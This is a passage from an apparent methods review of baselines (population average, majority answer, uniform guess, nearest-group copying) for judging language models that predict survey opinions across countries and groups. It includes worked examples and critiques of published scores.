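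The score of 0.509 is hard to reconcile with the baseline's definition. Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained on the same countries' answers to the same questions, and it scored 0.826 with a random country in the prompt. The average of those answers should do about as well or better, by the convexity argument. Even the zero-shot Llama 3 8B, which was not trained on any of the answers, scored 0.768.

The implied error is also surprisingly large. On a yes/no question, predicting 11% when the truth is 89% gives a 1-JSD of about 0.509. If the scores use the square root of JSD, predicting 22% when the truth is 78% gives about the same score. The average of 46 countries would have to be about that wrong on a typical question.

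Chae and colleagues' data suggest a much smaller error. Kenya, the only African country in their study, had a JSD of 0.027 from the six-country average over six questions. Removing Kenya from that average would raise the JSD to about 0.039, which gives a similarity of 0.96. If similarity were calculated from the square root of the JSD instead, it would be at least 0.80.

The scores on new questions raise a similar doubt. Avg_Culture should be a uniform guess for the African countries, but it scored 0.348. A uniform guess on a four-option question scores at least 0.45 on 1-JSD, even if every respondent chose the same option. On the paper's example, Andorrans' interest in politics, it would score 0.99. Using the square root of JSD lowers these figures to 0.26 and 0.89, so 0.348 is possible only if opinion on most of the questions is close to unanimous.

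The code and data are public, so testers can and should recompute this baseline. For each familiar question, they would average the answer distributions of the training countries that answered it, then score that average against the 1,179 African cells with the same function used to score the models. EMD is also worth adding, because the appendix gives only 1-JSD.

Recomputing the population average's score could put it ahead of fine-tuning. If the paper's scores are based on divergences, as it describes them, a recomputed score near Kenya's 0.96 would beat the best fine-tuned model's 0.881. If they are based on the square roots of divergences, Kenya's score is at least 0.80, which doesn't show which method would score higher. Six questions from one country are too few to predict the result for 150 questions and eight countries, but the published 0.509 should not count as evidence that fine-tuning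 beats the population average.

Huang and colleagues' results also lack a sound baseline. Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B gave a JSD of 0.142 on the African countries, and their method lowered it to 0.133. Without a reliable population average, we can't tell whether either method does better than predicting the same answers for every country.

### Other groups' answers against a model's activations

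*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) compared a population average with a language model, using Americans' answers to 15 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel. The 169 groups were built from six pairs of attributes, and each combined two attributes, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. Within one pair, each respondent belongs to a single group, so the other groups' answers include none from members of the held-out group.

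Robbani used Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, and took the model's own answers from the probabilities it gave to the option letters. Robbani also trained a probe, a simple linear model that predicts a group's answer distribution from the language model's activations, which are the numbers inside the network as it processes the prompt. Each test prediction was for a group missing from the probe's training data. The baseline for that group was the mean of the other groups' real answers to the same question.

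For groups defined by age and party, the average EMD (not rescaled) was 0.133 for the baseline, 0.211 for the probe, and about 0.300 for the model's own answers. For groups defined by education and income, it was 0.135 for the baseline and 0.234 for the probe. The probe's errors were thus 59% and 73% larger than those of the baseline, which ignores the group.

Comparing the population average with the probe follows the matched-information rule, because the probe had trained on other groups' answers to the same questions. Mistral-7B's own answers were zero-shot. Overconfidence does not explain their larger error, because adjusting how sharply the model's probabilities favoured one option reduced the error only from 0.300 to 0.298.

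The model's answers also hardly depended on the group. When Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt, the predictions moved by less than 2% of their error. In one case, the actual answers of people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 points, but the prediction moved by 1.7. Like the population average, Mistral-7B predicted nearly the same answers for everybody, but its predictions were less accurate than the average. An instruction-tuned version responded a little more to the identity, with predictions moving by 3.9% of their error, but its error was nearly twice as large. Newer and larger models may respond more strongly, so the test is worth repeating on them.

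The probe was more accurate than the model's own answers because it better predicted the overall answer to each question, but there was little sign that it better predicted how the groups differed. Robbani ranked the groups on each question by predicted opinion and compared that order with the real one. The average rank correlation was 0.02 to 0.07 for a probe using all the activations of one layer, depending on the pair of attributes, and 0.06 to 0.11 for the model's own answers. Rankings from two fresh samples of the same groups would have correlated at 0.81 to 0.86, so the groups did differ in a consistent order.

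The population average cannot rank groups either when it predicts the same answers for all of them. When Robbani recalculated the average for each group with that group left out, its rank correlation was about −0.99.

### The leave-one-out trap

Leaving out one group at a time is a natural design when there are few groups, because each prediction can use all the others. It also gives every group a slightly different population average. Suppose N groups have a mean of μ on a question, and the held-out group's own value is y. The mean of the other groups is

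(Nμ − y) / (N − 1).

N and μ are the same whichever group is left out, so each one-point increase in y lowers the prediction by 1/(N − 1) of a point. The group with the highest real value therefore gets the lowest prediction, and the entire ranking is reversed. Holding out each of the four example countries in turn gives the following results for religion.

| Held-out country | Real % yes | Average of the other three |
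|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 66.0 |
| B | 80 | 69.3 |
| D | 78 | 70.0 |
| C | 40 | 82.7 |

The correlation between the two columns of figures is exactly −1, and adding more groups does not change this. With 46 countries, the predictions would span only 1/45 of the real range, but correlation does not depend on the size of the range.

Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, prove that this happens with any data. They also show that, because of it, predicting the negative of the training average each time ranked the held-out cases perfectly even though the yes/no labels were random.

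In a test of value prediction, the trap makes the baseline look far too weak. A model that ranks groups at random has an expected correlation of 0, which seems much better than the baseline's −1, although neither uses any information about how the groups differ. The trap can also make a trained model look worse than it is, because many models pull their predictions towards the average of their training data. Austin and colleagues trained logistic regression, a standard statistical model, on random data, where the ranking score should be 0.5. Its average score was 0.23 when they left out one case at a time. Random forests and nearest neighbours, two methods that pull predictions less strongly towards the average, scored 0.48. A value-prediction model that is fine-tuned again for each held-out country could score too low for the same reason.

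Pooling questions can hide the problem. In the example, the leave-one-out averages have a correlation of −1 on religion and −1 on trust, but the correlation across all eight cells is +0.55 because religion has higher figures than trust in most of the countries.

Distance measures do not have this flaw. The errors in the table, from 8 points for D to 42.7 for C, are those a forecaster would have made without seeing the held-out country's answers. The leave-one-out average is the right baseline for TVD, EMD or JSD, and only its rankings and correlations across groups are meaningless.

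To compare rankings, a tester can hold out several groups together, as Cao and colleagues did with their African countries. All the held-out groups then get the same average, so its correlation with their real answers is undefined, as it should be for a prediction that doesn't rank the groups. Robbani used a half-split design for the same reason. If the tester repeats the test with different held-out sets, they should calculate the correlation within each set and then average the results, because Austin and colleagues found that pooling predictions across sets still leaks information. Even with 100 of 250 to 300 cases left out at a time, their useless rule scored 0.55 on average instead of 0.5.

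Austin and colleagues' remedy is to keep the training average constant. For yes/no labels, they remove one training case whose label is the opposite of the held-out case's. On 49 public datasets, this raised the median ranking score of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. Survey shares are harder to balance, because the training countries rarely include one that exactly offsets a held-out country with 78% yes. Holding out several groups at once is usually simpler.

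## The majority answer: always predicting the most common response

The population average predicts shares, but many tests of individual-level models ask for one answer per person and count how often it is right. The baseline for such a test should also give one answer. The majority answer does, and a tester can look for the most common option in three sets of answers:

- **All seen groups:** average their answer distributions on the question and predict the option with the largest share.
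- **The target group:** predict the option that this group chose most often.
- **The test data:** predict the option that the respondents being scored chose most often.

Only the version based on all seen groups is a fair baseline for a held-out group, because the other two use answers that would not be available when predicting that group's responses.

In the four-country example, A, B and C average 70% yes on religion and 30% yes on trust, so the overall majority answers are yes and no. Each is right for 78% of D's people. No predictor that knows only the country can do better. If it answers yes on religion for a randomly chosen share s of D's people, its expected accuracy is

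0.78s + 0.22(1 − s) = 0.22 + 0.56s,

which is highest when s = 1. A predictor that matches D's distribution exactly, answering yes for 78% of people at random, is right only 66% of the time.

The choice of version matters more for C, where most people disagree with the other countries. When C is held out, the majority answers from A, B and D are right for 40% of its people, while C's own majority answers are right for 60%. Using C's own answers would raise the baseline's accuracy by 20 percentage points, but those answers would not be available in a real forecast.

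The majority answer is a suitable baseline for accuracy but not for distance measures. Treated as a distribution, it puts 100% on one option, so its total variation distance (TVD) from D's answers is 0.22, compared with 0.08 for the population average. If the score is the average number of scale points between prediction and answer, the best single prediction is the median answer.

*PrivacySIM* (2026), a benchmark about privacy decisions rather than values, computes the majority answer from the test data. Always predicting the most common answer to each question scored 48.8%, while the best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 40.4%. The data used to find the most common answers included the evaluated users' own answers, whereas the model was given nobody's decisions. With many participants, one person's answer rarely changes which option is most common, so the baseline's main advantage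 is probably its access to other people's answers. The split-half design of *When Synthetic Users Fail*, described earlier, keeps the evaluated answers out of the fitting data.

### Sixteen models on six new questions

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) compared language models with two majority rules on 10,000 World Values Survey answers from 12 countries. The six questions covered the importance of family, men as political leaders, confidence in religious institutions and in government, and whether homosexuality and wife-beating are justifiable. For each answer, the model received a roughly 60-word description of the respondent, including age, sex, country, religion and broad values, and returned one number.

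The table shows the two rules and some of the models. "Spread kept" is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the human answers, calculated for each country and question and then averaged.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Spread kept |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 52.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned on the survey | 52.8% | 58% |
| Tulu 3 70B, before fine-tuning on the survey | 49.7% | 64% |
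| Tulu 3 70B, after fine-tuning on the survey | 57.9% | 50% |
| Most common answer per country and question | 63.2% | 0% |

Ziaei writes that every model falls between the two rules, but the paper's detailed results show 12 of the 16 scoring below the simpler rule's 52.6%. Those 12 include ten of the eleven models not fine-tuned on the survey. The best model, the fine-tuned Tulu, scores halfway between the two rules. Its 95% interval runs from 52.0% to 63.8%, so its lead over the simpler rule is uncertain, although an interval for the difference between the two would probably be narrower.

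Tulu's lead comes entirely from the questions on which people disagreed more. On wife-beating, it predicted the majority answer, "never justifiable", for all 1,544 respondents and was right 79% of the time. On the importance of family, about 90% of people gave the same answer, and Tulu scored 88%. On the other four questions, the majority answer scored roughly 37%, GPT-4o 38% and Tulu 46%, assuming each question had about the same number of respondents.

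The fine-tuning data covered 15 other questions and all 12 countries, so the test measured prediction on new questions and gives little indication of how well the models would predict a country absent from that data. The results also understate how well the models did on new questions. Ziaei describes only the 63.2% figure as in-sample, but the fitting data contained no answers to the six test questions, so the 52.6% rule must have used withheld answers too. Tulu therefore beat a rule that had better information, and GPT-4o's near-tie does not show that it had no useful information about the respondents.

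The descriptions leaked information that helped the models, because one of the value ratings in them was calculated partly from each respondent's own answers to the questions on male leaders and homosexuality. Without those two questions, Tulu's lead over GPT-4o falls from 5.1 points to 2.8. Ziaei does not report the majority answer's score on the remaining four questions.

### Training for accuracy and the loss of spread

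Predicting the most common answer maximises accuracy, so training that rewards correct answers pushes a model towards the majority answer for each kind of person it can distinguish. These predictions leave out minority opinions, so they vary less than people's answers do.

One of Ziaei's experiments shows how a reward can do this unintentionally. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives a reward for each. The reward was the answer's frequency among people in the same country, divided by the frequency of the most common answer. In D, answering yes on religion would earn 1 and answering no 0.22/0.78 = 0.28. A model that answered in the right proportions would average 0.84, but one that always answered yes would average 1. With this reward, the accuracy of a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, rose from 38.4% to 47.5%, while the spread it kept fell from 73% to 21%. A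 reward based on how close each answer was to the respondent's own changed almost nothing, so the incentive does not guarantee that training will succeed.

Ziaei fine-tuned Tulu with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. The preferred answer was the respondent's own, and the rejected one was a different answer from someone else. Overall, the model's predictions had half the spread of the human answers, or a quarter of the variance. They had 70% to 87% of the human spread in the five Western countries, but only 16% in Ethiopia and 11% in Nigeria. The loss of spread doesn't show in the accuracy figures, since the model was right more often for Nigerians (60.9%) than for Americans (53.1%). On the question about wife-beating, Kenyans' average answer was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10, but the model predicted 1 for all of them.

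Most of Tulu's loss of spread happened before it was trained on any survey data. The Llama model it was built from had 122% of the human spread, so its answers varied too much. General instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, cut this to 59% and added only 0.9 points of accuracy. The spread was 64% after further general training, and fine-tuning on the survey then lowered it to 50%.

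Predicting one answer per person from limited information also inevitably loses some of the spread in answers. Ziaei estimates that predicting the average answer of people with the same description would keep about 31% of the spread. By that standard, the fine-tuned Tulu model's predictions varied more than necessary in the Western countries and too little in Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya. Ku and colleagues found that both conventional supervised models and language models lost spread. The language models were less accurate, but the diversity of their answers was more realistic.

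Fine-tuning a model on survey answers can also restore the spread in its responses. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured the probability that two independent answers to a question match, and divided the model's probability by the human one. In D, two random people agree on religion 66% of the time and two majority answers always agree, so the majority answer has a ratio of 1.5. Skobelev and colleagues trained four small models on individual answers from three surveys, including the World Values Survey. Before training, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four had median ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move the ratio further from 1, and one model's ratio on the General Social Survey rose to 2.22 before it recovered.

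The two studies are compatible because they trained and measured their models differently. Skobelev and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which minimises cross-entropy loss. This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real share of each answer, so minimising it does not push a model to abandon minority answers. Ziaei suggests that it leads a model to predict the average answer, but that is true of squared error. Skobelev and colleagues also measured the model's probabilities directly, whereas Ziaei's main results use only its most likely answer.

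But that choice does not explain Tulu's loss of spread. When Ziaei drew answers at random from Tulu's probabilities, the spread rose only from 50% to 51%, so the probabilities themselves had become too concentrated. Ziaei did not repeat this check on the model trained with supervised fine-tuning.

A tester should report the spread alongside accuracy, but a prediction can match the spread of a group's answers and still be wrong. For example, predicting 22% yes on religion for group D, when the true figure is 78%, gives a match ratio of exactly 1 because both figures have the same spread, yet the prediction is off by 56 points.

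### The uniform guess as a reference point

The uniform guess, which chooses between yes and no at random, is a much weaker baseline than the majority answer. It is right for 50% of D's people, compared with 78% for the majority answer. Yet it is the only simple baseline in some published studies.

Early language models often gave answers close to uniform. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey on subjects such as health insurance and employment. They averaged over different orders of the answer options because the models tended to choose whichever option was labelled A. On average, the models' answers were no closer to those of the US population, or of any state, than to a uniform distribution. Even GPT-4's answers were closer to the population's than to uniform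 on only six questions. This seemed to change above 70 billion parameters, where instruction tuning brought models' answers closer to the census answers.

A prediction can be closer to uniform than to the population's answers and still be more accurate than a uniform guess. For D, a prediction of 60% yes on religion is 10 points from uniform and 18 from the true figure of 78%, but a uniform guess is off by 28.

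Near-uniform answers can also make a model seem to represent some groups better than others. The uniform guess misses A, B and D by 40, 30 and 28 points but C by only 10, so a model with no information about the groups would appear to share C's values. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in opinion surveys too. Santurkar and colleagues had found that models without instruction tuning were most aligned with lower-income, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. A simpler explanation for that result is that those groups' answers were the closest to uniform.

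Newer work shows that good models do beat the uniform guess. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers and choices, using the score

S = 100 × (1 − model's TVD / average TVD of the uniform guess in the same dataset).

A perfect prediction scores 100, and the uniform guess averages 0 over a dataset. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, scored 40.80, and ten models scored below 0. Scores rose with model size, so today's models may well do better.

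Averaging the denominator over the dataset avoids dividing by zero when people's answers are exactly uniform, but it makes scores on part of a dataset hard to interpret. In the four-country example, the uniform guess has an average TVD of 0.27, so it scores −4 on D and 63 on C. So a model can score above zero on one group or question without beating the uniform guess there.

The score compares the model's error with the uniform guess's error. It does not measure how far the model's predictions are from uniform, so the 40.80 does not support Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the best model's predictions are closer to uniform than to the human answers. For example, a prediction of 94% yes on religion for D would score 41, although it is 44 points from uniform and only 16 from the truth.

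Both simple rules for D score above 0 without any knowledge of the country. The population average scores 70 and the majority answer scores 19. On a yes/no question, the majority answer has a lower TVD than the uniform guess whenever more than 75% of people give the same answer.

Instruction tuning has a similar effect in SimBench. It raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but lowered them where opinion was most divided. The effect switched from positive to negative at an entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 0 means everyone agrees and 1 means all options are equally popular. For a yes/no question, that is roughly a 76–24 split, close to the point where the majority answer starts to beat the uniform guess. This similarity may be partly a coincidence, since many of the benchmark's questions have more than two options.

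Hu and colleagues also tested whether models could predict the answers of specific groups, using questions where groups differed most. All five models in this comparison scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower for specific groups than for the general population on the same questions. For groups defined by how religious they were, the average drop was 9.9 points.

In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that a model can beat a uniform guess without knowledge of demographic groups. They asked two small models to predict Americans' answers to 31 World Values Survey questions, with and without a description of up to eight attributes such as age, education and religion.

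| Predictor | Accuracy without description | Accuracy with description |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 27.3% | not applicable |
| Llama 2 13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Both models beat the uniform guess by about 10 points or more without any information about the respondent, and adding the description made no significant difference. Taday Morocho and colleagues recommend that researchers always report a run without the description. They did not report a majority-answer baseline, which would have shown whether the models did better than predicting the most common response for every American.

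## The nearest seen group: copying a neighbour's answers

The population average and the majority answer each give every held-out group the same prediction. Copying the nearest seen group is the simplest way to give different groups different predictions. It needs only one easily obtained fact about the held-out group, such as which countries border it. A model that beats the population average but does worse than this rule may have learned little more than that neighbouring countries resemble each other.

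The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a distance between groups, such as the number of kilometres between capital cities.
2. Choose k, the number of neighbours to use, and a rule for breaking ties. Write down all these choices before looking at any test answers.
3. For each question, average the answer distributions of the k nearest seen groups that answered it.

If pᵢ(g) is the share of group g choosing option i, the predicted share is

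qᵢ = (1/k) Σ pᵢ(g), summed over the k nearest seen groups.

In the four-country example, suppose B borders D. Copying B (k = 1) predicts 80% yes on religion and 20% on trust. Each prediction is 2 points off, compared with 8 points for the population average. Averaging A and B (k = 2) predicts 85% and 15%, both 7 points off. With k = 3, the rule averages every seen country, so it is the same as the population average.

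### How many neighbours to copy

Copying one neighbour can be worse than using the population average, because the copy includes everything peculiar to that neighbour. Suppose groups' departures from the population average on a question have variance σ², and the departures of any two near neighbours correlate at ρ. The population average then has an expected squared error of about σ². The mean of k neighbours has an expected squared error of

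σ²(1 − ρ)(1 + 1/k).

Copying the neighbours is therefore more accurate only if ρ is above 1/(k + 1). With one neighbour, its departures must correlate with the target's at more than 0.5, but with four neighbours the correlation need only exceed 0.2. Using more neighbours cancels out their peculiarities, but each extra one is usually less similar to the target, so ρ tends to fall as k grows.

A compromise is to start from the population average and add only part of the neighbour's difference from it. For a single neighbour, the best fraction to add is ρ. The expected squared error is then σ²(1 − ρ²), which is never higher than that of either rule alone. In the example, B is 10 points above the average of 70% on religion, so adding half of that difference predicts 75% for D, which is 3 points off.

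A tester can choose k by holding out each seen group in turn and predicting its answers from the others. Suppose A and B are each other's nearest country, and B is also the nearest to C. On religion, copying the nearest country (k = 1) gives errors of 10, 10 and 40 points for A, B and C, an average of 20. Averaging the other two countries (k = 2) gives errors of 30, 15 and 45, an average of 30. The tester would therefore choose k = 1, without using any of D's answers.

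### Geography, language and income

Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, measured how much of the variation between nations is explained by the distance between their capitals and by how closely related their languages are. They used language relatedness as a sign of shared cultural ancestry. The two measures often explained more than half of the variation in values and economic development.

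Whether geographic or linguistic distance works better depends on the subject. Both geography and language mattered for traditional versus secular values. For individualism, the strictness of social norms, and the survey's scale from survival to self-expression values, language was a clear predictor, while the evidence for geography was weak or absent. For confidence in institutions, language explained only about 7% of the variation, though the 95% interval ran from 0 to 53%. A tester with questions on several subjects could therefore choose a distance for each subject in advance.

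National income is another simple way to choose the neighbour. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed World Values Survey answers from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries with similar GDP per person held similar values throughout the period, and geographical closeness became a stronger predictor of similarity over time. Values diverged worldwide but converged within regions. If that continues, copying a geographical neighbour's answers should improve relative to using the population average in newer survey waves.

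The same trend makes old answers risky to copy. When the survey first reached Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. In the latest figures, the share had fallen to 18% in Australia and risen to 49% in Pakistan. The neighbour's answers should come from the same wave as the test whenever possible.

### Distance based on other survey answers

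The most direct approach is to measure how differently two groups answer other questions. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, did this for 80 countries with a measure borrowed from population genetics, the cultural fixation index. For one question and two groups of equal size, it is

F = (H_T − H_G) / H_T.

H_T is the chance that two people drawn from the combined population give different answers, and H_G is the same chance for two people drawn from one group, averaged over the groups. F is 0 if the groups have identical answer distributions and 1 if each group is unanimous but they disagree. If 45% of one group and 55% of the other say yes, F is 0.01, and if the shares are one third and two thirds, F is 0.11. The distance between two countries is the average of F over many questions.

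In the four-country example, D's distance from B is 0.0006, from A 0.027 and from C 0.15. But these distances use D's answers to the two test questions, so a tester could not use them to choose a neighbour. A tester can instead measure distance on one half of a questionnaire and score predictions on the other. When Muthukrishna and colleagues kept a random half of their questions, distances from the United States still correlated at 0.95 with those based on all the questions, and distances from China at 0.87.

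The matched-information rule still applies. If the model received none of the held-out country's answers, a baseline that uses half of them has an advantage. Published distances have a milder version of this problem. Muthukrishna and colleagues calculated theirs from survey waves between 2005 and 2014, so in a test on a later wave, these distances still use the held-out country's earlier answers, often to the same questions.

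Geographical distance can be a misleading guide to cultural distance. Vietnam and Kyrgyzstan both border China, but their published cultural distances from it are 0.057 and 0.161. Australia is culturally closer to the United States (0.035) than Mexico is (0.077). Linguistic distance cannot separate Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Across all countries, cultural distance from the United States correlated with geographical distance at only 0.21 to 0.29, and hardly at all with linguistic distance.

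These correlations need not contradict the strong effects that Claessens and colleagues found, because they cover only distances from the United States and China, and most of the world is far from both. The nearest-group rule depends only on whether the closest countries are similar. Distances from a reference country also don't show how far apart two other countries are. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States and about equally far from China, but they are further from each other (0.261) than from either of those countries.

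The index also merges "very important" with "rather important" so that national differences in answering style don't inflate the distances. It can therefore select a neighbour that shares the target's views but holds them much less strongly. If the test uses EMD on the full answer scale, it is safer to measure distance with EMD on other questions.

*Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries* (White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan, 2021) applied the same index to religious groups in 88 countries. People of the same religion were culturally similar across borders, even after allowing for geography and language, but nationality predicted their values more strongly than religion did. For Catholics in a held-out country, the best match may be Catholics in a neighbouring country, but if the survey covers other groups in their own country, those groups may be closer.

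The nearest demographic group is often obvious, such as the next age band or level of education. Regions within a country are also natural neighbours, but held-out regions are much easier to predict in some countries than in others. Muthukrishna and colleagues found an average cultural distance between regions of 0.11 in India, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States. Predicting a held-out US region accurately is therefore weak evidence of generalisation.

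### European neighbours against two language models

Wang provides the clearest published test of this baseline. The test covered 42 questions in the 30 countries of the European Social Survey, with 685 simulated respondents per country. Wang tested Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the main results are for Qwen, which did better. For each question, Wang correlated the predicted country means with the real ones, then took the median correlation across questions.

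The baseline predicted each country's mean from the average of the other countries in its region. A second version combined region with the logarithm of GDP per person. For each question, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the error is the average gap between predicted and real means. The error reported below is again the median over questions.

| Predictor | Median correlation | Median error |
|---|---|---|
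| Qwen, full description of each respondent | 0.44 | 0.180 |
| Average of regional neighbours | 0.55 | 0.056 |
| Region and national income | 0.62 | 0.052 |

On a scale from 0 to 10, the model's predictions would be off by 1.8 points and the neighbours' answers by about 0.6. The neighbours' answers were closer on 41 of the 42 questions.

Much of the model's error was a constant shift on each question, in the same direction for every country. Correcting this shift would require the real answers. It would cut the median error by about 64%, to roughly 0.064, but the uncorrected average of the neighbours' answers would still be slightly more accurate.

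Wang did not test the population average, but its error can be estimated. The model's country means had only 28% of the real spread between countries. With that spread and a correlation of 0.44, the corrected model's error would be about 9% below the population average's error, which would therefore be around 0.07. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different calculations. It suggests that most of the neighbours' advantage over the model came from information about how Europeans in general answer each question, and a smaller part from information about the region.

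The comparison of rankings is much closer. When Wang gave Qwen only the name of the respondent's country, its median correlation was 0.52. Two identical runs typically differed by 0.06 on a question, so 0.52 and 0.55 are effectively tied.

The neighbours' 0.55 is also probably too low, because the leave-one-out trap described earlier reverses the order of the countries within each region, which lowers the score. All of the baseline's success at ranking comes from differences between regions.

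Adding income lets the rule distinguish countries within a region. The tester should then refit the regression without each held-out country, or that country's answers will leak into the prediction. The tester also needs a plan for countries with no neighbours. Israel was the only country in its region, and dropping it from the comparison raised the correlation for region and income from 0.62 to 0.67.

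These results may not hold for all language models. Both models are small, the prompts were all in English, and Europe has an unusual number of surveyed neighbours to copy. The models also received no survey answers, whereas the baselines used those of up to 29 other countries. Wang concludes that a researcher who already has such answers should not use the model to extend them, and cites similar results for life satisfaction, where ordinary regression beat four language models across 64 countries. Larger models might do better, although Eriksson and colleagues found that even GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were poor at predicting how everyday norms differ between societies.

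### Why pooling the questions gave 0.822

The model's median correlation was 0.443, but the correlation over all 1,260 combinations of country and question was 0.822. Pooling inflates a correlation when the questions have different averages, and here the averages were further apart because some answer scales ran from 0 to 10 and others from 1 to 4. A model could therefore predict much of the variation just by staying within each question's scale.

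As in the leave-one-out example, the pooled figure hid reversed rankings on single questions. On 11 of the 42 questions, the model's ranking of countries correlated negatively with the real one. The lowest correlation was −0.82, on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Calculating a separate correlation for each country over all the questions also hid the problem, since those correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.91.

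Ten of the 11 reversals were on questions where a higher number meant less of what the question asked about. Most prompts gave only a range such as "1-5", without labelling the ends. When Wang repeated 22 of the questions with both ends labelled in words, the median correlation on them rose from about 0.32 to 0.65. So the original prompts understated how well the model could rank countries, although the 0.65 is not comparable with the neighbours' 0.55, which covers all 42 questions. A fair test should give the model the same labels the respondents saw.

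### What the country's name contributed

Wang also varied the description of the respondent to find out where the model's ranking of countries came from. All results below are for Qwen without labelled scales.

| Information in the prompt | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Age and gender | −0.03 |
| Age, gender and country | 0.52 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| Full description without country or region | 0.34 |
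| Full description without region | 0.42 |
| Full description | 0.44 |

Almost all of the model's success came from adding the country's name to age and gender. Further details did not improve it, and adding political views or socio-economic details to the short description lowered the correlation. The model did not use those details to predict individuals well either, as the median within-country correlation between its predictions and people's real answers was at most 0.028.

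Removing the name from a full description had a smaller effect, because other details still gave clues to the country. A simple classifier could identify the country from the remaining text 28.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% by chance. The name's effect also depended on the direction of the scale. Including the name improved the ranking on 27 of the 29 questions with an ordinary scale, but on only one of the 13 with a reversed scale. When the scales were labelled, it helped on most questions of both kinds.

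In a third experiment, Wang replaced every country's name with a wrong one and kept the rest of the description. On the questions with an ordinary scale, the median correlation between the model's answers and those of the respondents' real country was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one. The model must therefore have used the name, but its answers did not simply switch to those of the named country. Scoring them against that country instead improved the correlation by a median of only 0.012, with a 95% interval from −0.068 to 0.122.

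This result supports the earlier objection to Cao and colleagues' random-country control, since a wrong name did more harm than leaving the name out.

None of this shows whether the model had learned survey results, stereotypes or general facts about each country. Wang calls the name's effect a "country-level assumption", meaning a single expectation for the country that is not refined by details about the respondent. A table of regional averages similarly gives everyone in a region the same prediction.

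### Groups missing from training in the United States

Suh and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on demographic groups instead of countries. They trained on 22 US groups and tested Llama 2 7B on 23 others, using survey questions that were also new to the model. The table shows the EMD for some of the new groups. "Fresh sample" is the error expected from resampling the group's own respondents. The zero-shot model's error is above that limit, and "gap closed" is the share of the difference that fine-tuning removed.

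| Group missing from training | Fresh sample | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 0.023 | 0.185 | 0.096 | 54.8% |
| Very conservative | 0.026 | 0.208 | 0.107 | 55.5% |
| Midwest | 0.016 | 0.153 | 0.095 | 42.5% |
| Roman Catholic | 0.018 | 0.145 | 0.098 | 37.1% |
| Orthodox Christian | 0.083 | 0.221 | 0.180 | 29.8% |
| Race: other | 0.050 | 0.180 | 0.144 | 27.5% |

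On average, fine-tuning closed 43.1% of the gap for the new groups and 46.7% for the groups in the training data. The model did almost as well for age groups, although the training data contained no age groups. It did worst for Orthodox Christians and for people whose race was recorded as "other". Suh and colleagues suggest that the "other" category is too varied to infer from White, Black, Hispanic and Asian respondents.

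The small difference between new and familiar groups could mean that the model learned how a group's description relates to its opinions in general, or that most of its improvement has nothing to do with the group. To separate these explanations, Suh and colleagues measured the distance between a target group's real answers and those of another human group. They compared it with the distance between the target's real answers and the model's predictions when the prompt named the other group.

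Among people, the further apart two groups were in education level, the more their answers differed. The fine-tuned model reproduced this pattern, even though it had trained on only two of the six levels, while the original model did not. This is good evidence that fine-tuning taught the model something about groups, but it does not show that the model is more accurate than copying a neighbour's answers. The predicted differences between groups can follow the right pattern even when the prediction for every group is wrong.

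A tester can also use the same two distances to compare copying with the model. For each target, copying would have been more accurate if the distance to the closest human group in the training data is smaller than the distance to the model's prediction for that target. Suh and colleagues used the distances only to compare patterns, and their baselines do not include copying another group.

Robbani's results, which also come from Pew surveys, suggest that other human groups' answers would often be closer than the fine-tuned models' predictions. For groups defined by age and party, averaging the other groups' answers gave an EMD of 0.133 before rescaling. Rescaled, this is 0.067 if every question had three options and 0.044 if every question had four. The fine-tuned models of Suh and colleagues scored 0.094 to 0.106 on the groups they had trained on. The comparison is only suggestive, because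 Suh and colleagues tested on questions selected because groups disagreed about them, which would make another group's answers a worse guide.

Copying a neighbour's answers would also have used information that the models lacked, because they had not seen anyone's answers to the test questions. So if copying had predicted better than a model, that would not show that the model had failed to generalise from its own data.

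### Holding out a whole region

A neighbour's answers are useful only if the neighbour is in the fitting data. Suppose A, B and D belong to one region and a test holds out all three. Only C remains, so the nearest-group rule and the population average both predict 40% yes on religion for D, and both miss by 38 points. A model that misses D by 20 points would do much worse than copying B but better than copying C.

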